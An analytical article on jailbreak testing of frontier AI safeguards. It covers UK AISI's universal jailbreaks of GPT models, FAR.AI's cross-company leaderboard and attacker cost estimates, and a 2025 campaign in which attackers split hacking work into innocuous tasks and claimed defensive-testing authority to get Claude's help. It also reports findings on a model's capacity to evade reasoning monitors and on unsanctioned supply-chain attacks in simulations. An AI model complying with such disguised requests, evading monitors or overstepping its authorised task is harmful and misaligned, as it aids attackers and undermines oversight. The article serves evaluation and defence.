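UK AISI already does some of the testing for OpenAI that CNAS wants American agencies to do. In spring 2026 it attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and its experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts on its own.

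OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* give the same account.

The repair may well have worked. OpenAI said that its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate campaigns by outside red teams. But OpenAI already knew of those attacks, as Anthropic did when it tested the Fable 5 repair. A retest by the people who found the hole would also show whether the repair is running in the product. The configuration fault makes that check important, because a safeguard that works in the laboratory doesn't protect anyone if the company sets up the released system wrongly. A retest would also show how long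 the same people need to find another way in. Their first search took six hours. If the second takes sixty, the repair has made attacks much slower, but if it takes six again, OpenAI has closed only one of many routes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: stronger filters around the model

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July in three versions, Sol being the most capable. This time UK AISI was able to retest the safeguards. It attacked them in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had found, but the institute expected further testing to find similar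 ones.

The institute had inside information, as it did in its work on Anthropic's classifiers. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw each classifier's verdict, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer.

The institute got through even though OpenAI had added considerably more filtering. GPT-5.5 already had a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology, and if so, a slower "safety reasoner", itself a language model, compares the content with a list of threats and blocks what is too dangerous. For Sol, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals as Anthropic's probes do. If the signals suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Internal signals differ between models, so OpenAI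 has to retrain these classifiers for each one.

Automated systems also look for harmful projects split across several conversations, though OpenAI gives no figure for how often they succeed.

OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. It also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. That figure is hard to interpret, because a filter can block more by catching more attackers or by stopping more honest programmers. OpenAI expected some honest programmers to be blocked and gave users a button to retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

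A better measure comes from OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. The company tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original filters | 10.0% |
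| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

With the filters' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved almost as many tasks as the normal one, so refusal training gave almost no protection against this attack. The filters stopped most of the attack before OpenAI made a specific fix. The final result of zero applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about.

### GPT-6 Astra: stronger refusals inside the model

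For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, OpenAI concentrated on the model itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often three models refused the same sets of jailbreak attempts. OpenAI ran these tests without the released product's filters.

| Jailbreak attempts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
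| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Sol have almost the same cyber score, which suggests that any security gains in GPT-5.6 came from outside the model. Astra's higher score is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 94.4%.

However, the comparison overstates Astra's improvement over earlier models. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write attacks that would get past earlier GPT models, so the older models score badly by design, as OpenAI acknowledges. The attacks weren't designed to defeat Astra, and an attacker who targeted it would probably get through more often than the attacks in the table did.

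A model can also learn to recognise the style of the attacks it trained on. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training. The published score combines both halves, so it doesn't show whether Astra does worse against the unfamiliar attacker, or by how much.

### What the other 8.5% is worth to an attacker

Astra gave in to 8.5% of the cyber attempts. A real attacker can try again, so a single attempt says little about the eventual outcome. If every attempt has the same chance of success, and the attempts are independent of each other, then

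chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.915^n.

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol (41% each) | GPT-6 Astra (8.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 83% |

An attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts to succeed with Astra and between two and three with Sol. The training has raised the number of attempts needed roughly fivefold, which is a useful gain but not close to a guarantee that attacks will fail.

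The 59% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that each attempt works half the time on 17% of requests to Astra and never works on the rest. The average success rate is still 8.5%, but an attacker who picks a request at random and tries it ten times succeeds only about 17% of the time, and further attempts hardly help. On the other hand, attackers learn from refusals, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first.

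OpenAI ran a second test that more closely resembles a persistent attacker. Automated attackers changed tactics in response to the model's answers, and the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of n attempts. These attackers also had not been used in training. Astra did better than its predecessors, and this is stronger evidence that its resistance extends to new attacks than the fixed-prompt results are.

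A serious intrusion takes many steps. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argued that if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each step, the effort required "increases exponentially". That is true if one refusal sends the attacker back to the beginning, but if the attacker can simply repeat the failed step, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the number of steps. At 12 attempts per step, a 30-step intrusion would take about 360 attempts.

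But about 320 of those attempts end in a refusal, and each refusal gives OpenAI a chance to notice. If the company closed an account after one refusal in a hundred (an invented figure), the attacker would have only about a 5% chance of finishing the project on one account, while someone who needed a single answer would have a 90% chance. Account checks therefore work best against long projects. Even then, an attacker who kept the answers already obtained would lose only about three accounts, so the checks' effectiveness depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new one.

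### Stricter refusals for suspect accounts

OpenAI can close a suspicious account or limit what Astra will do for it. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious set of refusals for such accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use cyber work that the model normally allows. For example, Astra might help an ordinary user check whether a flaw is exploitable, but it refuses the same request from a suspected user. OpenAI's monitoring also covers more of a suspected user's past activity.

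The measure changes both the model and the system around it. The model has learned both sets of refusals, but an outside system decides which set applies, so the stricter set protects only as well as that system identifies attackers.

When an account passes certain risk thresholds in OpenAI's monitoring, automated systems, and sometimes staff, examine it more closely. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together or search for flaws on a large scale can count against a user. Penetration testers and bug-hunting researchers do both for a living, so they are the users the system is most likely to flag by mistake. They can apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak, but the company is extending it in phases and some will have to wait. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will catch some valuable defensive work.

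OpenAI's restrictions can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app, and all their requests may arrive under that company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an optional identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can restrict one person without restricting everyone who uses the app.

A new account has no suspicious history, so it presumably starts with the ordinary refusals. An attacker can also spread a project over several accounts or take over an account that OpenAI already trusts, and OpenAI lists both in its threat model. A skilled attacker who needs only one or two answers may never produce a suspicious pattern. A careless one might notice the stricter refusals and move to a new account.

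OpenAI has not said what share of the accounts it restricts belongs to honest users, or what share of abusive accounts it misses. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot judge whether the restrictions mostly hinder attackers or defenders.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of dangerous abilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition, and it released the model two days later.

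The rating rested partly on a test in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It did somewhat less well in tests by Irregular, a security firm. It solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target.

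OpenAI said that several safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release: the new refusal training, the monitors carried over from GPT-5.6, the account checks, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber work. It also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if it appears to be doing something its user never authorised. OpenAI based the decision partly on a longer internal report, which it keeps private in part because publishing it could help attackers.

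Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra before release, with feedback on which layer had stopped them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to unlock prohibited help, and OpenAI then assessed how much of the model's ability remained. OpenAI's own automated search, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company says it has put mitigations in place.

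The system card does not report a UK AISI test of Astra's cyber safeguards. That is a serious gap, because the institute had bypassed the safeguards of both previous models. A repeat test by the same team, with similar access and the same goal, could have shown whether a jailbreak now takes days instead of hours. The four firms' failure is encouraging, but they had also tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had fixed everything they found in that model before launch, while UK AISI was still bypassing its safeguards.

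UK AISI did study whether monitors could follow Astra's reasoning. It found that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra also obeyed instructions about how to word its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether the model does so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has become harder to monitor. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning.

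Later in September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on. The finding concerns the model overstepping its instructions rather than a user misusing it, but it still weakens the case for release, which covered both dangers and relied on OpenAI's finding that Astra stayed within its authorised task better than Sol did.

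For biology, the card includes an outside test of the whole protected system. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so part of the gain came from refusing more often in general.

### GPT-6.2: a step back and a repair

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November, alongside two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

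Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Two months earlier, OpenAI had presented stronger refusals as a main advance of GPT-6 Astra, but its successor lost some of that strength during development. Evidently, strong refusals don't carry over from one model to the next unless the developer checks them and, if necessary, retrains them.

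OpenAI also tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests. According to Infobae, the company admits that this hinders some legitimate research into software flaws and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. Defenders without special access therefore get less help from the more capable model.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how the layers performed separately. On 30 October, the testers reported that a version of the model with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, a problem GPT-6 Astra had not had in the same kind of test. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

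The classifiers were therefore blocking requests that the model itself had largely stopped refusing. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed that its protection came mostly from the classifiers.

### Changes to the model and changes around it

The common view that only changes to the model count as real safety, and filters don't, is partly right. Refusals still work when a filter is switched off or badly configured, as in the version of GPT-5.5 that UK AISI received. In September, Astra's refusals also improved far more than any other layer for which OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison on the same attacks.

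But attackers can jailbreak refusals too, and for hosted models the evidence doesn't show that either kind of safeguard is consistently better. Filters provided nearly all the protection against the best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusal training added almost none. In SecureBio's first round, the classifiers still worked when the model's own refusals failed. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 got past the refusals and the filters together.

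Filters are usually easier to repair than refusal training. A company can retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did in under an hour in its experiment, whereas new refusal training can change how the model behaves elsewhere and so needs wider testing. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since OpenAI restored GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals within a week. However, SecureBio says that all the versions shared the same underlying model, so OpenAI may have done so without retraining. Activation classifiers also lose part of this advantage, because each new model needs its own.

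Refusal training and classifiers protect best together when they fail on different attacks, which is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers. As a rough illustration, suppose that 8.5% of attempts get past the refusals, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra, and that the monitor misses 19.4% of harmful content, as in its tests of Sol. If the two failures were independent, about 1.6% of attempts would get past both, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be 15%, compared with 59% for refusals alone. If every attempt that got past the refusals also got past the monitor, the chance would stay at 59%.

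To find out where a real system lies between those extremes, testers need to run the same new attacks on versions of one model with different layers removed. SecureBio had three of the four versions needed: one with no biological safeguards, one with refusals only, and one with all the safeguards. It didn't have a version with classifiers but no refusals, which would show how much the classifiers can stop on their own.

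## The same attacks tried on four companies' models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published evidence that their latest safeguards resist attack, but it doesn't show whose are stronger because the companies used different attackers, questions and standards of success. Anthropic counted attacks that got answers to most of a set of weapons questions, while OpenAI counted refusals of individual prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that companies also usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with a competitor's. MLCommons, an industry consortium that designs AI benchmarks, had earlier run jailbreaks on 39 systems, but it published the results without naming the systems, so buyers couldn't use them to choose between products.

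FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

### Building and testing the attacks

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests with the help of an AI model, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose. Outside specialists reviewed that half. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

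The team first sent every request ten times without disguising it. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave a harmful answer to one request, and Grok gave harmful answers to 15. Gemini looked as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol on these plain requests, and the two differed only under attack.

The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Examples include role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, almost none of these techniques works alone, and many of the best resemble conning a gullible person. A program picked 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

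Running 1,500 combinations on 360 requests for every model would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped any that worked on fewer than four. A combination that works 20% of the time passes this stage by luck about 6% of the time, while one that works 85% of the time almost always passes. The remaining combinations had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and then on at least 75% of all 72 in the domain. FAR.AI calls a combination that passes the last stage a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

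An AI judge scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer counted only if it passed all three tests.

### Two models broke and two held

The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
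|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two searches together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many of these combinations share techniques, so Grok doesn't have 448 separate vulnerabilities. The success rates are more informative. Of the combinations the red-teamer chose, which weren't tailored to either model, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini.

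Biology was the exception, as the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. The red-teamer's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

The filters may explain much of this pattern. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain request before it reached the model. Gemini's system blocked at least 97% of biology requests and under 3% of the others. Grok's system blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and fewer than 10% elsewhere. Fable 5's system blocked every request in all five domains. Filtering at this stage explains the GPT-5.6 Sol result less well, because its system let most requests about chemistry, explosives and radiological weapons reach the model and still yielded no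 universal jailbreak. Either the model's own refusals or a later filter must have stopped the attacks, but the test can't distinguish between them.

Google and SpaceXAI evidently know how to protect a domain. In The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says biology is better protected partly because companies made their first voluntary commitments about it and good safeguards take about a year to develop. It is also easier to draw a line in biology than in chemistry, where international treaties already publish the names of weapons agents and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

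### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

The researchers got the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found for it. By that calculation, the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it works. The appendix therefore adds a second estimate, for an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the survivors on 103. That many attempts are enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates. In simplified form,

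cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $0.10 and 5% of combinations survive the first eight requests. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination, which cost about $1.28. If one combination in 50 is universal, the search costs about $64. The last factor corrects for near-duplicates, because ten successes that all rely on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones. If this factor were two, the cost would double to about $128.

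With the real data, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the fuller estimate is $206. The lower figure is apparently the simpler average. The post also says that $58 bought an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support that, because most jailbreaks from the random search were universal in only one domain and none was universal in biology.

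For Claude and GPT there is nothing to divide by, since the search found no jailbreaks. The researchers can only work out how common jailbreaks could be without the search finding one. If a share p of all combinations worked, then

chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail = (1 − p)^1000.

When p is 0.3%, this chance is about 5%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would need to try more than 330 on average to find one that does. The failures set no upper limit on that average, because the true share could be zero. The leaderboard therefore lists the cost as "over $14,200" instead of an exact figure.

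The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. The appendix gives the same lower limit, $14,200, for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, although the models' prices differ. That figure hardly changes when the attacker no longer drops weak combinations early, whereas Gemini's typical cost rises from $393 to $3,300. The lower limit therefore seems to include a full test of every combination, which a sensible attacker wouldn't pay for.

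A fairer comparison uses the costs for an attacker who always runs the full test, which are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, again without biology. The gap is then at least 15-fold for Grok, but for Gemini in the cyber domain it may be only a little more than twofold. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

All these figures cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time, the cost of building tools like FAR.AI's, or the cost of new accounts after a ban. Gleave considers bans a weak obstacle, though, because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply.

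### What the test leaves out

FAR.AI used only static attacks because adaptive ones would have been too expensive to run on so many combinations. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI's adaptive attacks had got past the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, often within hours. A model that scores zero on the leaderboard may therefore still have jailbreaks that a skilled team can find in a day. UK AISI had inside information, though, and Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

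Adaptive attacks can also change the models' ranking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test in which Cisco attacked 15 models, first with single messages and then over several turns. The attacks' success rates rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models, from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest rate of all, about 8%, over several turns.

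Cisco's results broadly agree with FAR.AI's for the four companies in both studies, since Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result, 88%, with its reasoning mode off, as it is by default. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the rate, and Cisco found no model card or public benchmark that mentioned the difference. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so people who use those models at lower settings may have less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

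The test also covers only text chat, not tasks that models carry out with software tools. This limitation matters most in the cyber domain, where an attacker may want the model to do the break-in itself.

The automated judge makes mistakes too. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that rate, a combination that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the successful attacks, so even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67%. The misses can't be spread evenly, because some combinations passed the threshold in explosives even though the judge missed 27% of the successful attacks there. Strong jailbreaks probably produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Even so, the counts for Grok and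 Gemini are likely to be too low, and their good results in biology are less certain than they appear.

For Claude and GPT, the staff read 200 answers from slightly older models and found no jailbreaks. That supports the finding of zero successes, but it doesn't show how many successes the judge would miss on those models.

Finally, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct or would make an attacker more capable. The researchers based the judge's checklists on answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model anyone can download, so an answer could pass while offering nothing beyond what DeepSeek would have provided. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, and a newer one by Anthropic researchers that found almost no loss of accuracy in recent models. The leaderboard therefore measures how easily safeguards fail, but is little help in estimating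 how much harm would follow.

### A minimum that competitors already meet

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably extract actionable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

FAR.AI based the standard on what some developers already do. It recommends filters on requests and answers, monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. It also asks companies to test attack techniques in combination, since a model may resist each one alone but fail against a combination. Every defence a company needs is publicly described and already used in some competitor's product, so a company that fails the standard can't argue that the problem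 is unsolved. Governments could require models to meet the standard before buying them.

Passing the standard is much weaker evidence about a model's safety than failing it. The standard follows industry practice rather than a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so a model could pass and still be too dangerous to release. Companies could also train against the listed techniques. FAR.AI sent them the unredacted findings before publication, which should help them fix the weaknesses, but a later pass on the same attacks would be weak evidence, like Anthropic's 99% result against the technique that Amazon reported. FAR.AI can draw new combinations from the same 67 techniques, and it plans to revise the list. Adaptive attacks would make the standard considerably harder to pass by training on known attacks.

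Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

Shah is right that the leaderboard doesn't grade severity. A shared scale such as the Frontier Model Forum's would help, because each company now decides what counts as serious. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI has shown similar findings to two developers. One made the problem a top priority, and the other said it wasn't on its roadmap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Gleave has direct experience of this because FAR.AI tests models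 for many developers before release, but that also means the group has working relationships with much of the industry it ranks.

### Attackers who can switch companies

If Claude refuses an attacker, they can try Grok. In the simple model of the attacker's two costs, using a rival's model is one way of "getting it elsewhere". FAR.AI's fuller estimates give approximate prices.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
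|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

If all four models can answer equally well, the attacker pays the lowest price in the row. For explosives that is $164, and it would stay the same even if Anthropic made its safeguards ten times stronger. If SpaceXAI brought Grok up to Claude's level, the price would rise to $316. It would exceed $14,200 only if Google did the same, and downloadable models could keep it lower even then. The companies with the weakest safeguards can therefore improve everyone's security the most, but each achieves little by acting alone, which is a good argument for a common minimum standard.

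The argument depends on the cheap model being able to do the task, and a model with weak safeguards can still be capable. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found in July that the latest flagship models had similar average performance but scored anywhere from 16 to 93 on its security index. In a small test of finding and exploiting flaws in websites, Grok 4.6 solved 21 of 100 tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 22 (BB Arena, 2026).

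However, a frontier model may be able to do things that other models can't. An attacker who needs Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits, for example, can't replace it with a weaker model that refuses fewer requests. The AI Security Institute estimated that the most capable open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how long such a lead lasts.

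Capability can be added to the calculation by multiplying the value of the job by each model's chance of completing it:

expected profit = value × chance of success − cost of getting past the safeguards.

Suppose an intrusion is worth $20,000, the best model would succeed 60% of the time, and a weaker one 5% of the time. These figures are invented. With no safeguards on the best model, the attacker would use it and expect to make $12,000. If getting past its safeguards costs $14,200, the attacker would expect to lose $2,200. The attacker would then switch to the weaker model, spending $206 and expecting to make $794. The attack still happens, but its chance of success has fallen from 60% to 5%, so the best model's safeguards have prevented most of the expected harm even though a poorly protected competitor is available.

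The same safeguards achieve very little when every leading model can answer the question. Much of FAR.AI's test consists of such questions, at least for Grok and Gemini, since their jailbroken answers passed the judge. The weakest-model argument therefore applies more directly to FAR.AI's chemistry and explosives results than to the most advanced hacking.

### Newer models and later rankings

These rankings go out of date quickly. In August, a separate test by F5 Labs also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. Since then, Grok 4.7, at a high reasoning setting, has taken third place in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with a score of 93.31. SpaceXAI may have made large improvements within months, as FAR.AI said was possible. But F5 Labs uses different attacks, so its result doesn't show how Grok 4.7 would do against FAR.AI's.

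FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard with each major release. In December, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A single attempt broke the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. For biology, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. Google's model remains easier to break than OpenAI's. But these rates are for individual attempts, so they can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI measured in universal jailbreaks.

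iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. If attempts were independent, ten of them would break Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards at least once about 44% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's about 13% of the time.

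## Misuse that looked like legitimate work

FAR.AI and the other testers measured how hard it is to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Many real attackers avoid refusals by sending requests that look like ordinary security work. In the best-documented case, hackers working for a state used Claude to break into companies and government agencies before Anthropic noticed them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

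Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

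The attackers built their own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming and other computer tasks. After a human operator entered a target, the software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software tracked the overall plan and combined the results, so the instructions to Claude never had to include the purpose of the whole operation.

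The operators still had to get past Claude's refusal training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing, and Claude complied.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, which it inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Claude also slowed the attackers down by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so they had to check its results.

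Anthropic says it eventually detected the espionage group because the attack was sustained; no single request gave the group away. At the attack's peak, the software sent thousands of requests at a rate of several per second, which no person could do by hand. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The group used 30 hacking techniques and the median account used 16, but several accounts rated low-risk in the paper used more than 30. The group stood out because its software could chain the techniques together with little human help.

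Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then Claude had already extracted data from some victims. There were also signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams, and banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic hasn't published when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went undetected.

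### What a single request cannot show

Suppose Priya's friends are planning a surprise party. One of them asks a colleague when Priya leaves work on Friday. The colleague can't tell whether the friend is planning a party or wants a lift home, because the question is the same either way. Other friends order a cake, book a room at a restaurant and buy flowers. Each business sees an ordinary order, and only someone who saw all of them would guess that a party was planned. If a friend tells the restaurant that Priya's husband has approved the booking, the restaurant has to take the friend's word for it.

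A classifier that judges one request at a time can't reliably detect misuse that looks like legitimate work, because the harm lies in the sender's purpose or in the combination of requests, and neither is in the text of a single request.

| Tactic | What one request doesn't show | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | Whether the sender really has permission | Proof from outside the conversation |
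| Divided task | The other pieces of the project | The same user's other sessions |
| Several accounts | That one person controls them all | Shared payment details, network addresses or similar requests |
| Several companies | The answers the user got elsewhere | Information that companies share with each other |

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through, as designed. The company concluded that when nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

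### Attackers who simply claimed permission

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published a study of prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Because the logs came from the attackers, they could include misuse that the AI companies never detected.

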